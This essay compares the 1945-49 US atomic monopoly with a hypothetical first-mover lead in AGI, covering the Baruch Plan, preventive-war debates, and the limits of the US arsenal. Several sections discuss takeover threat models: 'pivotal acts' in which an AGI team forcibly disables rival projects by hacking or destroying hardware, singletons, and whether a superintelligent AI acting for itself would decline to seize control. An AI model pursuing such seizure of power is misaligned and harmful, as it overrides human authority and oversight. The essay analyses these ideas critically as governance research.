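# Differences between the US atomic monopoly and a first-mover lead in AGI

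## What was the atomic monopoly, and what would an AGI lead be?

From July 1945 to August 1949, only the United States had atomic bombs. It dropped two on Japan but used none over the next four years to stop other countries from building their own. Historians call this period the atomic monopoly. People who write about the dangers of artificial intelligence often discuss it because they think one company or government may someday hold a comparable lead in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Some think the leader should use that position to stop everyone else from building AGI, while others think it could not do so or should not try. The American record is evidence on these questions only to the extent that the two situations are alike.

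### The monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The United States exploded the first atomic device in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945, in a test code-named Trinity. Its builders were not sure it would work. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the Los Alamos laboratory that designed it, had bet ten dollars that it would fail, according to the Department of Energy's *The Trinity Test*. The explosion released as much energy as 21,000 tons of TNT, about four times what most people at Los Alamos had predicted.

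Three weeks later, on 6 August, an American bomber dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima. The Department of Energy's *The Atomic Bombing of Hiroshima* estimates that about 70,000 people probably died from the immediate effects and over 100,000 by the end of the year, though nobody will ever know the exact number. A plutonium bomb fell on Nagasaki on 9 August, and Japan offered to surrender within days. President Harry Truman had announced the weapon on the day of the Hiroshima attack, so other governments learned at once that an atomic bomb could work and that the United States had one. That month, Joseph Stalin launched a crash programme to build a Soviet bomb, as the historian David Holloway recounts in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*.

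The United States did not expect to keep its atomic monopoly. In November 1945 it declared with Britain and Canada that no single nation could have a monopoly of atomic weapons. Four years later, Truman recalled that declaration and his own earlier remark that the essential theory was already widely known (Truman Library, 1949).

The United States had roughly three options. It could leave the Soviet programme alone, attack while nobody else had the bomb, or try to put the technology under international control. The government tried international control. In early 1946 a board of consultants, following Oppenheimer's lead, proposed an Atomic Development Authority, an international body that would itself hold the facilities, materials and processes needed to make bombs. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the proposal gave the body this role because an agency that only policed other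 people's work would not know enough to recognise a threat as it arose.

The board had left out penalties to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union, but Bernard Baruch, the elder statesman whom Truman chose to negotiate at the United Nations, added them. Under the Baruch Plan, which he presented on 14 June 1946, violators would face "immediate and certain" punishment, and no country could use its Security Council veto to escape it. The United States would keep its bombs until adequate controls were in place. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a convention that would ban atomic weapons first, with enforcement measures to follow and no change to the veto. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* describes the six months of debate that followed, in which neither side compromised. At the end of December the UN's Atomic Energy Commission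 approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the Soviet Union could still veto the plan in the Security Council, and by early 1947 the plan had failed.

A better offer would probably not have worked. Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, condemned the plan as a device for preserving the American monopoly, and American officials refused to consider concessions on its main structure. But Holloway also quotes Gromyko, forty years later, as certain that Stalin would not have given up building his own bomb. This is a participant's recollection, not a document from 1946, but it is consistent with the crash programme the Soviet Union had begun ten months before Baruch spoke.

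Some prominent people wanted the United States to threaten the Soviet Union or to attack it. The philosopher Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann, who had worked on the bomb, are the two whom later writers usually name, although their proposals differed and historians still dispute what exactly each man urged, and when. The government did neither. An attack of this kind would have been a preventive war, one that a state begins in order to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. (A state that strikes because it believes an attack is imminent is doing something else, and international lawyers and moral philosophers generally judge it less harshly.)

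The American monopoly ended after four years and about six weeks, when the Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, on 29 August 1949. The Soviet Union kept the test secret, but American aircraft picked up the debris, and Truman announced the test on 23 September. Burr (2009) documents these events from declassified papers.

### What an AGI lead would be

An AGI lead would be a period in which only one group has AGI. Its length is the lag, the time between the leader reaching a capability and its nearest rival doing so. The lag for the bomb is known because both dates are on record. The lag for AGI is unknown, and people might disagree about it even after the event, because IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* acknowledges that experts have not settled what should count as AGI.

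A machine that merely matched skilled people would be very useful to its owner, but it would not obviously let the owner stop every rival. The more dramatic claims depend on AGI leading to something more capable. AI research is intellectual work, so an AGI could do it, and the better AI that resulted could do it better still. This loop is called self-improvement. If it ran far enough, it might lead to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. A group could have AGI for some time, perhaps a long time, without getting superintelligence. Much of the disagreement over the atomic comparison arises because some writers have AGI in mind and others have superintelligence in mind.

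The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world, and he has considered whether the United States had one in the late 1940s. A holder that used this advantage might create a singleton, which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Such an agency could prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and could effectively control major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

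The definition allows the agency to take many forms, including a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a sufficiently powerful machine, or even a moral code that everyone had adopted and that enforced itself. Each would be able to solve global coordination problems, including dangerous arms races. In Bostrom's view, the drawback is that if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilisation goes bad with it, and no neighbouring state remains that could invade, take in emigrants or set a better example. He thinks a singleton could plausibly form after a breakthrough in AI, because an agency with a decisive lead could use its technology to keep others from catching up.

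A decisive strategic advantage describes what a leader is able to do, and a singleton describes the world that might result. Neither term implies that a leader will use its advantage to create a singleton, and the United States did not take that step with the bomb.

### Pivotal acts

Writers on AI risk call the action a pivotal act, though they do not all use the phrase in the same way. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for two decades that advanced AI could kill everyone, defined it as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* quotes that definition and warns readers against stretching it. By this definition, a pivotal act need not affect a rival. It would count, for example, if an AI scanned fifty human researchers and ran simulations of them at ten thousand times normal speed. The simulated researchers might have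 centuries of working time to solve the safety problem while everyone else's projects advanced by months.

Most discussions use the phrase more narrowly, to mean that the first group with a controllable AGI prevents everyone else from building a dangerous one. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2022) describes the usual version in order to oppose it. A team uses safe AGI to "forcibly (even if nonviolently) shut down all other AGI projects". By "forcibly" he means using methods that violate, or threaten to violate, private property or the norms of public communication. The team might hack into competitors' systems and destroy their data, send out tiny robots to wreck their hardware without directly hurting anyone, or generate mass media campaigns to get the companies closed by legal means. It might also demonstrate such a power and then bargain.

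The argument for such a drastic step is that one uncontrolled AGI anywhere could be a catastrophe for everyone. If AGI could cause human extinction unless its builders align it very carefully, making its goals fit human values, then one careful group is not enough. If the other projects keep running, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI sooner or later, and stopping only the most reckless competitor postpones this. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* quotes an example: if Facebook's AI laboratory were stopped from destroying the world, an open-source group might do it a year later. On this argument, the first group must stop all the other projects while it still can.

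Critch accepts the premises but rejects the conclusion. He argues that long before a company has AGI, it will probably have other surprising capabilities that it can show to influential outsiders, who can then help regulate the technology, so the company need not do the whole job alone and by force. One commenter under his post disagreed, noting that governments have seen frightening results from gain-of-function research (experiments that make pathogens more dangerous in order to study them) and still have not banned it. The commenter thought a unilateral act was far more likely to succeed than an agreement among governments, even allowing for the hostility it would provoke. Neither offers much beyond judgement and analogy, which is partly why the atomic precedent attracts so much attention.

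The stakes in the argument differ somewhat from those of 1949, when the United States lost its atomic monopoly and survived. A Soviet bomb was dangerous because of what Soviet leaders might do with it, and other governments could try to influence that decision. On the view that motivates pivotal acts, an unaligned AGI would be dangerous whatever its builders wanted. Someone who holds that view will accept sacrifices to prevent a second AGI even if the same sacrifices would have seemed absurd as a way to prevent a second nuclear power.

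"Controllable" is a weaker requirement here than it may sound. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky says he would accept a powerful AGI that carried out some pivotal engineering task with a less than fifty per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. He does not ask for perfect goals or proofs of safety. He thinks present techniques are not on course to meet even the much weaker requirement that the AGI not be almost certain to kill everyone.

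### What using a lead requires

Whether in 1946 or with AGI, the leader would need at least six things besides the lead itself to put a lasting stop to everyone else's work.

1. It needs enough power to stop every rival project, including the ones that are hidden or far behind. For the United States this was a matter of bombs and of aircraft to carry them, and at first it had few bombs. For an AGI project it would depend on what the AI could actually devise and build, about which the proposals above mostly make assumptions.

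2. It needs enough time. The lead has to last while the leader realises that it has one, settles on a plan and carries it out. Four years gave Washington room to spend half of 1946 negotiating at the United Nations. A lag of three months would leave no such room.

3. The cost must be bearable. This includes the deaths that the act itself causes, any retaliation, and the hostility that the leader would face afterwards. Bostrom warns that trying to create a singleton by force could be costly in a world where its opponents have significant powers of their own.

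4. Somebody must be entitled to decide. Truman held an elected office with authority over the armed forces. The head of an AI company does not. Critch thinks that humanity should develop ways to destroy the hardware of a runaway AI in an emergency, but that the teams building AGI should not be the ones planning to do it.

5. The leader needs to know who its rivals are, where they work and how close they have come. American intelligence did poorly at this. Three days before Truman announced the Soviet test, as Burr notes, CIA analysts repeated an estimate that gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb.

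6. It needs the means to keep the result in place. Another commenter on Critch's post asked what a team would do after it had melted the world's GPUs, the chips on which most advanced AI runs. Governments would treat the team as an enemy and rebuild the factories, and the race would start again in a worse mood. The commenter who had defended unilateral action conceded that destroying the chips once would not be a pivotal act unless something also stopped people from making new ones. The sceptic concluded that the team would have to become, in effect, a world government, and would need an AI capable of making it one safely.

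## What lessons have people drawn from 1945–1949 for AGI?

The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* reports that experts and government officials regularly compare the possible arrival of superintelligence with the birth of nuclear weapons, including the brief American monopoly. They draw different lessons from it. Some conclude that a leader may well hold back. Others see four years in which politicians ignored an obvious danger. Sceptics think the United States was never strong enough to stop anybody, so its inaction proves very little. The most comfortable view is that Washington was right to wait, because the world survived.

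These lessons cannot all be correct. A government does not show restraint by not doing something it was unable to do, and passing up the same opportunity cannot have been both wise and negligent.

### Restraint: a leader may decline to use its lead

The argument for expecting restraint is that the United States had, or could soon have had, an overwhelming military advantage, and prominent people had suggested ways to turn it into lasting control, but the government did not do so by force. On this view, a group can hold a decisive strategic advantage without creating a singleton, so nobody should assume that the first group with AGI will take over just because it can.

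Bostrom discusses the US atomic monopoly in chapter 5 of his book *Superintelligence*. According to KatjaGrace's summary for an online reading group (*Superintelligence 7*, 2014), he asks whether one AI project will get far enough ahead to dictate the future, and whether it would then form a singleton. He calls the US case "vaguely analogous" and says only that the United States "may have had" a decisive military advantage, or been in a position to get one. It could have built up its arsenal and threatened to destroy the industry behind any new nuclear programme, in the Soviet Union or elsewhere. Or it could have bargained for a United Nations with a nuclear monopoly and no vetoes. The Baruch Plan was a version of this bargain, so the United States did try to turn its lead into a lasting order, though not by force.

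Retellings tend to drop Bostrom's hedges. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, an article based on the chapter, says that the United States "had the opportunity" to create a singleton and that "quintessentially human considerations" prevented it. (The article also describes Stalin counting the votes of his Warsaw Pact allies in 1946, but the pact was not formed until 1955.) Bostrom himself only lists factors that might dissuade a human organisation from seizing control, and he does not try to establish which of them influenced Truman.

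He then asks whether the same things would hold back a superintelligent AI. The situation where the AI holds the advantage and pursues its own goals is different from the one where people hold the advantage and use the AI as their instrument. Advocates of pivotal acts have the second situation in mind.

Bostrom observes that a state will not usually stake all its territory on a ten per cent chance of a tenfold expansion. A state that valued territory in proportion to its size would be indifferent, since a tenth of ten is one. But if extra territory matters less the more a state already has, the bet is a bad one. If value grows as the square root of territory, for example, the gamble is worth 0.1 × √10, or about 0.32, against 1 for staying put. An AI need not have diminishing returns of this kind. One participant in the reading group thought that the United States would probably have refused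 a gamble with even odds of global hegemony and destruction, while an AI with no aversion to risk might have found it worthwhile. People in charge of a powerful AI would presumably still have this reason for caution.

People also follow rules that have little to do with maximising anything. They settle for what is good enough, refuse certain acts whatever the consequences, or behave as they think a president should. Bostrom argues that an artificial agent need not do any of this, but that doesn't mean it won't. An AI's goals will depend on how its developers build it, and the events of the 1940s offer no evidence about that. A human group with an AI would still follow its own rules.

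Uncertainty about the results can also deter people. Revolutions often fail to produce what their leaders promised, which makes people hesitate before an act that is irreversible, breaks norms and has no precedent. A superintelligence might foresee the results better, and so might people who took its advice. But they would have to trust it, which is a lot to expect of a group acting in haste because nobody is sure how to make AI safe.

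A conspiracy to seize power is also hard to hold together. Bostrom imagines a hundred people, of whom sixty could seize power and disenfranchise the rest. Thirty-five of the sixty could then do the same to the other twenty-five, and twenty of the thirty-five to the remaining fifteen. Everyone in the original hundred has reason to defend the existing norms, because they may be excluded next. An AI that is a single agent would not have this problem, since it has no factions. AI would only partly solve it for a human group. AI workers could replace many of the officers, engineers and officials who might otherwise refuse to cooperate, but the few people left in charge would still have to trust one another. KatjaGrace similarly argues that even if the United States could have dominated the world in the 1940s, it would have been hard for any small group of Americans to do so.

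The last restraint is the losses that using force would bring. Bostrom thinks the losses from conquest by nuclear war would have been "almost unthinkably large" even during the monopoly, while those from a negotiated agreement might have been fairly small. A big enough technological lead could reduce the losses from using force. In his extreme example, conquest would take only the press of a button and hurt nobody. This would weaken the restraint about as much for people as for an AI.

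The value of the American example depends on why the United States did not attack the Soviet Union during its monopoly. If Truman's government expected too many losses, a leader in AGI who expected fewer might decide differently. If it thought that Americans do not start such wars, the example is more reassuring, at least about leaders who think the same way. The example is almost no evidence of how an AI acting for itself would behave.

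### Neglect: politicians may ignore a clear danger

A parable that circulates among people worried about AI retells the early history of nuclear weapons as the story of a future country called Nacirema ("American" spelled backwards). Nacirema develops a technology of enormous promise, which stands for nuclear fission, and destroys whole cities when it tries out a prototype abroad. A hostile rival in the East is bound to copy the technology. A famous scientist who helped with the work, based on von Neumann, proposes an ultimatum that the rival accept inspections or face destruction. The politicians adopt neither his plan nor a better one, the rival catches up in half the time the experts had predicted, and an arms race begins. The narrator then admits that these events happened seventy years ago.

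The parable is a reply to people who expect politicians to respond once AI becomes visibly dangerous. Without the story, its argument is roughly as follows.

1. In 1945 the danger was about as plain as a danger can be, because everyone had seen what the weapon did.
2. Experts understood how arms races go, a highly credible person had a plan, and there were years in which to act.
3. Politicians did nothing that mattered, since the plan offered them no votes and nobody any profits.
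4. With AGI the warning will probably be less clear and the time shorter.
5. So politicians will probably fail again.

The third step is the weak one, because Washington did propose the Baruch Plan. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports Zaidi and Dafoe's view that the early postwar years were a rare moment when great powers seriously discussed avoiding an arms race and influential people considered giving up the monopoly. The outcome may count as a failure, but the parable's phrase "bureaucratic inertia" does not describe it well.

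It is also doubtful that anyone proposed the plan in the parable. One reader cited William Poundstone's book *Prisoner's Dilemma*, according to which von Neumann wanted a surprise attack, not an ultimatum. Russell did suggest an ultimatum, but to bring about a world government. The reader looked for a prominent person who had proposed using nuclear threats only to stop others from making fission bombs, and found none.

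The most damaging reply came from another reader, who argued that hegemony over the Soviet Union would not have been enough. The United States would have had to inspect every country that might become a rival. That would have required inspectors in every research institution, people who knew the local language and culture, and aircraft to search every place where somebody might build a reactor, all of which would have been difficult in 1945. The United States would also have had to make allies comply, willingly or not, and be ready to annihilate any state that openly defied it, without a single failure. On this view, the politicians accused of laziness had failed to do something that amounted to conquering the world.

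In an exchange about whether such threats work at all, the parable's author dismissed the example of Saddam Hussein, who had resisted inspections, arguing that Saddam wanted Iran to fear his weapons and assumed Washington needed him as a counterweight. That explanation may be right, but it describes a ruler defying an ultimatum for reasons the other side had overlooked, and Stalin might have had such reasons too.

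Other readers questioned the size of the danger. One argued that even an all-out war between the superpowers would not have caused human extinction. If so, the 1940s do not show how politicians behave when they believe extinction is at stake, and they might respond more seriously to a worse risk. Governments have also made some effort to reduce the danger since then, by limiting the spread of nuclear weapons and cutting stockpiles.

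A narrower lesson survives these objections. Powerful people paid attention to the bomb, and an arms race followed anyway because the Soviet Union wanted its own. Convincing politicians that AGI is dangerous would probably not be enough to slow it down, though it could be part of the effort.

### Impotence: the monopoly was never decisive

Perhaps the United States could not have stopped the Soviet programme whatever Truman decided. If so, he had no decisive advantage to decline or waste. People who hold this view cite the small number of bombs, the slow aircraft that would have carried them, and the secrecy around Soviet plants.

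One participant in the reading group suggested that the United States could have attacked Soviet cities with its first few bombs and made more while the Soviet Union was still in disarray. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942, and that losing a few cities might only have led it to overrun the rest of Europe.

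Whoever is right about the war, the sceptics correctly point out that a lead in time does not immediately make a country stronger. They say the United States had a working bomb in 1945 but could not mass-produce bombs until after 1950, when its monopoly was over. Their opponents reply that output was low because the country did not intend to use the bombs. They say the arsenal would have grown faster if wartime production had continued, and that it only had to be large enough to force a surrender. This is a fair point, but the United States would then have had to commit to this plan at about the time American and Soviet troops met in Germany, when the two countries were allies and nobody had yet tested a bomb.

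A leader also has to know how long its lead will last. Some American planners expected the Soviet Union to need ten or twenty years to build a bomb. Anyone who expected the monopoly to last until 1960 had little reason to gamble in 1947, because they did not know it would end in 1949.

People disagree about how much of this applies to AGI. One sceptic, who stressed how slowly bombs were produced, concluded that they are a bad guide to AI because anyone with a finished program can copy it almost for free. That is about half right, since the copies need chips to run on. Shulman and Armstrong see a much bigger difference in an extended abstract on arms races and "intelligence explosions" (very fast self-improvement). They argue that if AI research accelerated enough, a rival only months behind could be many generations of technology behind. The leader could then secure its monopoly "at much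 lower cost in resources and loss of life" than the United States would have needed. This conclusion depends on the acceleration being large.

In a guest contribution to KatjaGrace's summary, the AI researcher Paul Christiano expects the opposite. He argues that new technologies usually spread because a small group with an invention does further research more slowly than everyone else combined, and can normally earn more by selling or leasing the invention than by hoarding it. War weakens this tendency, but allies then share with one another until a few coalitions remain. He estimates that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become roughly ten thousand times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world, which he considers conceivable but unlikely.

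One participant objected that a project need not outproduce the whole economy, since it might be enough to overpower the world's armies or to steal faster than others produce. Christiano doubted the claim about theft because he thought AI was better suited to production than to war. He expected that governments would be more likely to seize a suddenly rich firm's assets than the firm would be to succeed in seizing theirs. He did allow that a rapid and unexpected jump in capabilities could change this. On that point he is closer to Shulman and Armstrong than their conclusions suggest, though they disagree about how likely such a jump is.

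### Patience: waiting was right because the world survived

A preventive war would certainly have killed a great many people, and the nuclear war it was meant to prevent never came. Advocates of patience conclude that a leader in AGI should tolerate its rivals.

A decision can turn out well and still have been a bad bet. Suppose that a preventive war kills S people, that a later war between two nuclear powers would kill N, and that striking early lowers the probability of the later war by d. If only deaths count, waiting is better when S is greater than d × N. With invented figures of ten million for S and five hundred million for N, waiting is better only if striking would have lowered the probability by less than two percentage points. Many people would reject the trade whatever the figures, because it means killing millions now to prevent something that may not happen. But anyone who defends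 patience by its results has accepted this kind of calculation, which depends on d, and nobody knew d in 1947 or knows it now.

In one online discussion of von Neumann's advice, a participant argued that whether he was right depended on how likely nuclear war had been. He was right if the Cold War carried a ninety per cent chance of total thermonuclear war and the world was lucky to escape it, but "totally nuts" if the fear of retaliation made peace almost inevitable.

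The absence of nuclear war during the Cold War is only weak evidence that letting the Soviet Union arm carried a low risk. Suppose someone starts out thinking it equally likely that this created a 5 per cent or a 50 per cent chance of nuclear war. After observing no war, they should give the 5 per cent hypothesis a probability of 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.50), or about 66 per cent. The famous near misses are not much help in estimating the risk either. The same participant argued that both sides had reason to look quick to retaliate while hiding the safeguards that would have stopped them, so outsiders may overestimate how close some incidents came to war.

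Survivorship bias also affects these lessons. If patience had ended in a nuclear war, fewer people would be around to draw lessons from it, and they would draw very different ones. This distorts the record only partly, since such a war would probably have left survivors. For a risk that could kill everyone, the distortion would be complete, because nobody would be left to record that patience had failed.

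Even if Truman was right, his reasons might not apply to AGI. Shulman and Armstrong point out that deterrence and the protection nuclear powers extend to their allies make one more nuclear power tolerable. They do not think another project on the verge of an intelligence explosion would be as tolerable, because merely developing the system could cause an accidental catastrophe or give its owner military dominance.

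### When a difference matters

A difference between two cases weakens an analogy only if the conclusion depends on that difference. For example, bombs need uranium or plutonium and AI does not. This undermines the claim that inspectors could find every rival by looking for uranium plants, but it doesn't affect the claim that a leader's own colleagues might refuse to help it seize power.

A difference between the two cases can also strengthen an argument that compares them. If politicians neglected the danger of nuclear weapons even after two cities had been destroyed, they are more likely to neglect the danger of AI, which has caused no comparable disaster. The same difference weakens the argument from restraint, because American leaders had seen what their weapon did to people, and the holders of an AI lead might not have seen anything similar.

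Scientists on the Manhattan Project, the wartime bomb programme, considered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone, but their calculations made this look extremely improbable. Shulman and Armstrong point out that no leader therefore had to decide whether a decisive weapon was worth a serious risk of destroying the world by building it. With AGI, that might be the main decision governments face, and the 1940s offer almost no guidance on how they would make it.

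People have also used nuclear history to argue against AI regulation. In *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, Shulman (2009) says that some people who expect very rapid AI progress dismiss attempts to slow it down because they think competition between jurisdictions would defeat any regulation. They sometimes cite the failures of nuclear counter-proliferation. Shulman's paper is about how software differs from the nuclear case.

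The broadest survey of such comparisons is Hatz's review of 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about governing AI. The works cover much more than the monopoly, and Hatz sorts them into four areas: the early development of a transformative technology, international security, international institutions, and domestic safety rules. They usually base the comparison on the scale of the possible harm, the mixture of civilian and military uses, and the strategic importance of both technologies. They also acknowledge large differences: AI is software and hard to monitor, it advances faster, private companies dominate it, and there is no agreement about its risks like the one that followed Hiroshima.

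Hatz's central finding is that the comparison can be useful even if the cases are not much alike. It is a source of concepts. For example, some writers have reworked mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", a standoff in which each power could sabotage the other's AI infrastructure. It is also a source of warnings, such as that rivals will reject a plan that locks in one country's lead, as the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan. It also makes radical proposals respectable, because serious people once proposed international control of atomic energy.

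This is persuasive within limits, but these are mostly ways of coming up with ideas. Predicting that an AGI leader will hold back, or advising it to strike, depends on the two cases sharing whatever produced the result in the 1940s. The selection of works probably also makes the analogy look more useful than it is. Hatz left out works that discussed it without engaging closely with a nuclear case, and works that made no recommendations for AI, so most of the 43 come from people who had already found nuclear history useful. The review does report two warnings from that literature, that there was only one such episode and that nobody can see what would have happened if governments had chosen differently.

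### One rival or every project

Advocates of preventive war in the 1940s wanted to attack only the Soviet Union, whereas a pivotal act, in the usual sense, has to stop every dangerous AI project in the world.

The United States only had to worry about some countries getting the bomb. Britain tested one in 1952, and that was no threat to Washington. According to the argument for pivotal acts, a careless ally with AGI is as dangerous as an enemy, and so is a rival laboratory in the same city.

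The more rival projects there are, the less likely a leader is to stop them all. If each project independently had a 2 per cent chance of evading the leader, the leader would have a 98 per cent chance of stopping a single rival but only about a 36 per cent chance (0.98^50) of stopping all of fifty. These figures are only an illustration, and the assumption of independence is doubtful. If the leader controlled something that every project needed, such as advanced chips, it would tend to succeed or fail against all of them at once.

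Destroying the Soviet programme would also have extended the US monopoly by only some years unless the United States went on policing other countries, since France tested a bomb in 1960 and China in 1964. Some people think it could have done this, because a country with an enforced monopoly could have sent inspectors anywhere at little risk of war. Doubters say that in 1968 the CIA was still saying Israel might start a weapons programme within several years, when Israel had already built a bomb.

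Shulman and Armstrong expect an AI agreement to be harder to police than a nuclear one. Bomb-makers need rare materials and large, recognisable equipment, while AI researchers need only skill and computers, so checking compliance would require very intrusive monitoring of scientists and their machines. Governments can punish a country they catch breaking a nuclear agreement, but a country that secretly set off an intelligence explosion might be too powerful to punish by the time anyone found out. Shulman and Armstrong also suggest that if early AI systems gave some powers a decisive advantage without causing a catastrophe, those powers could use the systems to enforce safety rules on everyone else and take the next steps slowly. The United States had no comparable tool in 1946, since it could use its bombs to threaten a country that refused inspection but not to carry out inspections.

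## Could the United States have used its monopoly to stop the Soviet bomb?

The United States could have hurt the Soviet Union badly, at least by 1949. But it probably could not have destroyed the Soviet atomic programme from the air at any point during the monopoly, because it had few bombs and did not know where to drop them.

### A small arsenal

In September 1945, Army Air Forces planners asked for at least 123 atomic bombs, and ideally 466, so that the country would be ready to fight any other power or group of powers. At the time, it had material for perhaps one or two. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought the numbers were excessive. The stockpile did not reach 123 until 1949, the year the monopoly ended.

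The figures below come from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*.

| Year | Bombs in stockpile | Built that year | Retired that year | Total yield (thousand tons of TNT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 40 |
| 1946 | 9 | 7 | 0 | 180 |
| 1947 | 13 | 4 | 0 | 260 |
| 1948 | 50 | 43 | 6 | 1,250 |
| 1949 | 170 | 123 | 3 | 4,190 |
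| 1950 | 299 | 264 | 135 | 9,530 |

If these are year-end totals, the 170 bombs listed for 1949 include some built after the Soviet test in August, so the United States had fewer than 170 while it was the only nuclear power. Norris, Cochran and Arkin say the stockpile grew slowly at first because materials were scarce and production was laborious. Working from preliminary data, they put the 1950 stockpile at 700, more than twice the declassified number, so even specialists could easily overestimate the early arsenal.

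Bombs in the American stockpile were not necessarily ready to use. When the new Atomic Energy Commission reported to Truman in April 1947, the country probably had parts for seven bombs, none of them fully assembled. A team of about forty people needed about two days to assemble one. Los Alamos had lost many of its staff after the war, and the air force still relied on the Manhattan Project and its civilian successor to assemble the weapons.

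The United States was also short of suitable aircraft. An ordinary B-29 needed a new frame, hook and wiring in its bomb bay to carry a bomb of four tons or more. Only 46 modified B-29s existed at the end of the war. Planners wanted 108 in the spring of 1946, but only 23 were still operational at the end of that year. The intercontinental B-36 began to arrive in 1948, but the Strategic Air Command, the air force's long-range bombing arm, did not fully deploy it until 1951.

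### Distance and bad maps

A B-29 flying from American soil could reach most Soviet targets only on a one-way mission. The air force seriously considered such missions. Major General Earle Partridge told a planning board in August 1947 that it would be cheapest to expend the crew, the bomb and the aircraft together. Another general doubted that this would work, because the crews were not stupid and might change the plan on the way. The one group trained to drop atomic bombs apparently had doubts too. A poster in one of its offices showed two men with long white beards waiting for rescue in the Ural Mountains.

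The alternative was to fly from bases closer to the Soviet Union. By 1949 the war plan relied on airfields in Britain, the Cairo–Suez area, Alaska and Okinawa, and most of the bombers would have started from Britain. This dependence on Britain would have been a serious obstacle to a preventive war. A British government that expected to join a war against a Soviet invasion would not necessarily have lent its airfields for an unprovoked attack, especially as Soviet forces could hit back at Britain much more easily than at America.

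The crews would then have had to find their targets. American planners depended heavily on photographs captured from the Germans, who had flown little over the Soviet interior. *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, 1949) reported that planners had enough information to attack only 30 of the plan's 70 target cities immediately. Aircraft would have had to scout the other 40 after the war began.

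Accuracy was doubtful too. At the Bikini tests in July 1946, a practised crew bombing anchored ships in good conditions missed its aiming point by several hundred yards. The 1949 study assumed that half the bombs would land within 3,000 feet of their aiming points. That might be accurate enough against a city, but an isolated reactor or laboratory is a much smaller target.

### The Harmon committee

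In October 1948 the Secretary of Defense asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, how the planned atomic attack would affect the Soviet war effort. They gave the question to a committee of six officers, two each from the army, navy and air force, under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon. Its report of 12 May 1949 was the first systematic estimate of what such an attack would do to the Soviet Union and whether it would decide a war.

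The officers studied Trojan, a plan for a war started by the Soviet Union. Bombers would attack 70 cities, 30 in the first two weeks and the rest by about the thirtieth day, using up most of the bombs available when the war began.

Harmon and colleagues estimated that this would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent, though not permanently. It could kill as many as 2.7 million of the 28 million people living in the 70 cities and injure another 4 million. The estimated losses varied widely by industry, from 70 to 95 per cent for high-grade aviation fuel, 60 to 75 per cent for oil refining and 35 to 50 per cent for steel to almost nothing for electric power.

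The committee concluded that the attack would not by itself bring about surrender or critically weaken the leadership's hold on the people. It expected most Soviet citizens to take the bombing as proof that official propaganda about foreigners had been right, and to become more willing to fight. It also expected the bombing to cause a psychological crisis, which the Allies could exploit with armies and propaganda if they acted quickly.

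The Soviet Union had lost about 27 million people in the war against Germany, roughly ten times the committee's figure of 2.7 million, and had kept fighting. The comparison is inexact because the wartime deaths came over four years and these would come in a month. But anyone who expected the smaller loss to make Stalin give in needed a reason to think he would respond differently this time.

All these estimates assume that every bomb reached its target. The Joint Chiefs had told the committee to leave the chances of delivery to a separate study. The committee estimated about 1.5 million deaths if half the bombs arrived and about 750,000 if a quarter did.

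The Joint Chiefs broadly accepted the report, but cautioned that its psychological findings were only informed opinions on a difficult subject. That caution was fair, because the officers had interviewed experts and read studies of the Soviet people, but no one had seen how survivors behave after atomic attacks on 70 cities. The Chiefs also thought that so much destruction in so short a time should slow the Soviet recovery.

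The committee still described atomic attack as the only way to do rapid and serious damage to the Soviet war effort, and it wanted the country to prepare to deliver as many bombs as possible. These officers thought the bomb would help greatly in winning a war, but that other forces would have to finish it.

### The atomic programme was not on the target list

Three and a half months before the Soviet test, Harmon and colleagues reported in a short paragraph of the study that there was too little confirmed knowledge to assign any bombs to Soviet atomic installations. They also had no evidence that bombs dropped on the 70 cities would destroy a significant part of the atomic programme by accident.

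By the last months of the US monopoly, a reactor at a closed site in the Urals had been producing plutonium for about a year. So the heaviest attack the United States could have made at that point might have killed more than two million people and left the reactor running.

An atomic attack would probably have done the Soviet bomb programme some indirect harm. The programme needed steel, machinery, trains and scientists, and many of these were in or near the target cities. But a Soviet government that had just suffered such an attack would have had strong reason to prioritise the bomb when allocating whatever remained. Harmon's committee did not try to estimate the net effect, and the evidence does not settle it.

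The surer way to end the programme would have been to defeat and occupy the Soviet Union, or at least to send in inspectors behind an army. Harmon's committee treated the air offensive as only one part of what victory would require. A preventive war to stop the bomb would therefore have been another world war, fought mostly by countries still tired from the last one.

### Western Europe as a hostage

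The Soviet army was the other reason for caution. Harmon and colleagues found that the atomic attack would at first do little to stop it from advancing quickly into parts of Western Europe, the Middle East and East Asia. Fuel shortages would slow it later, but the timing depended largely on how much fuel the Soviet Union had stored, which the committee could not establish.

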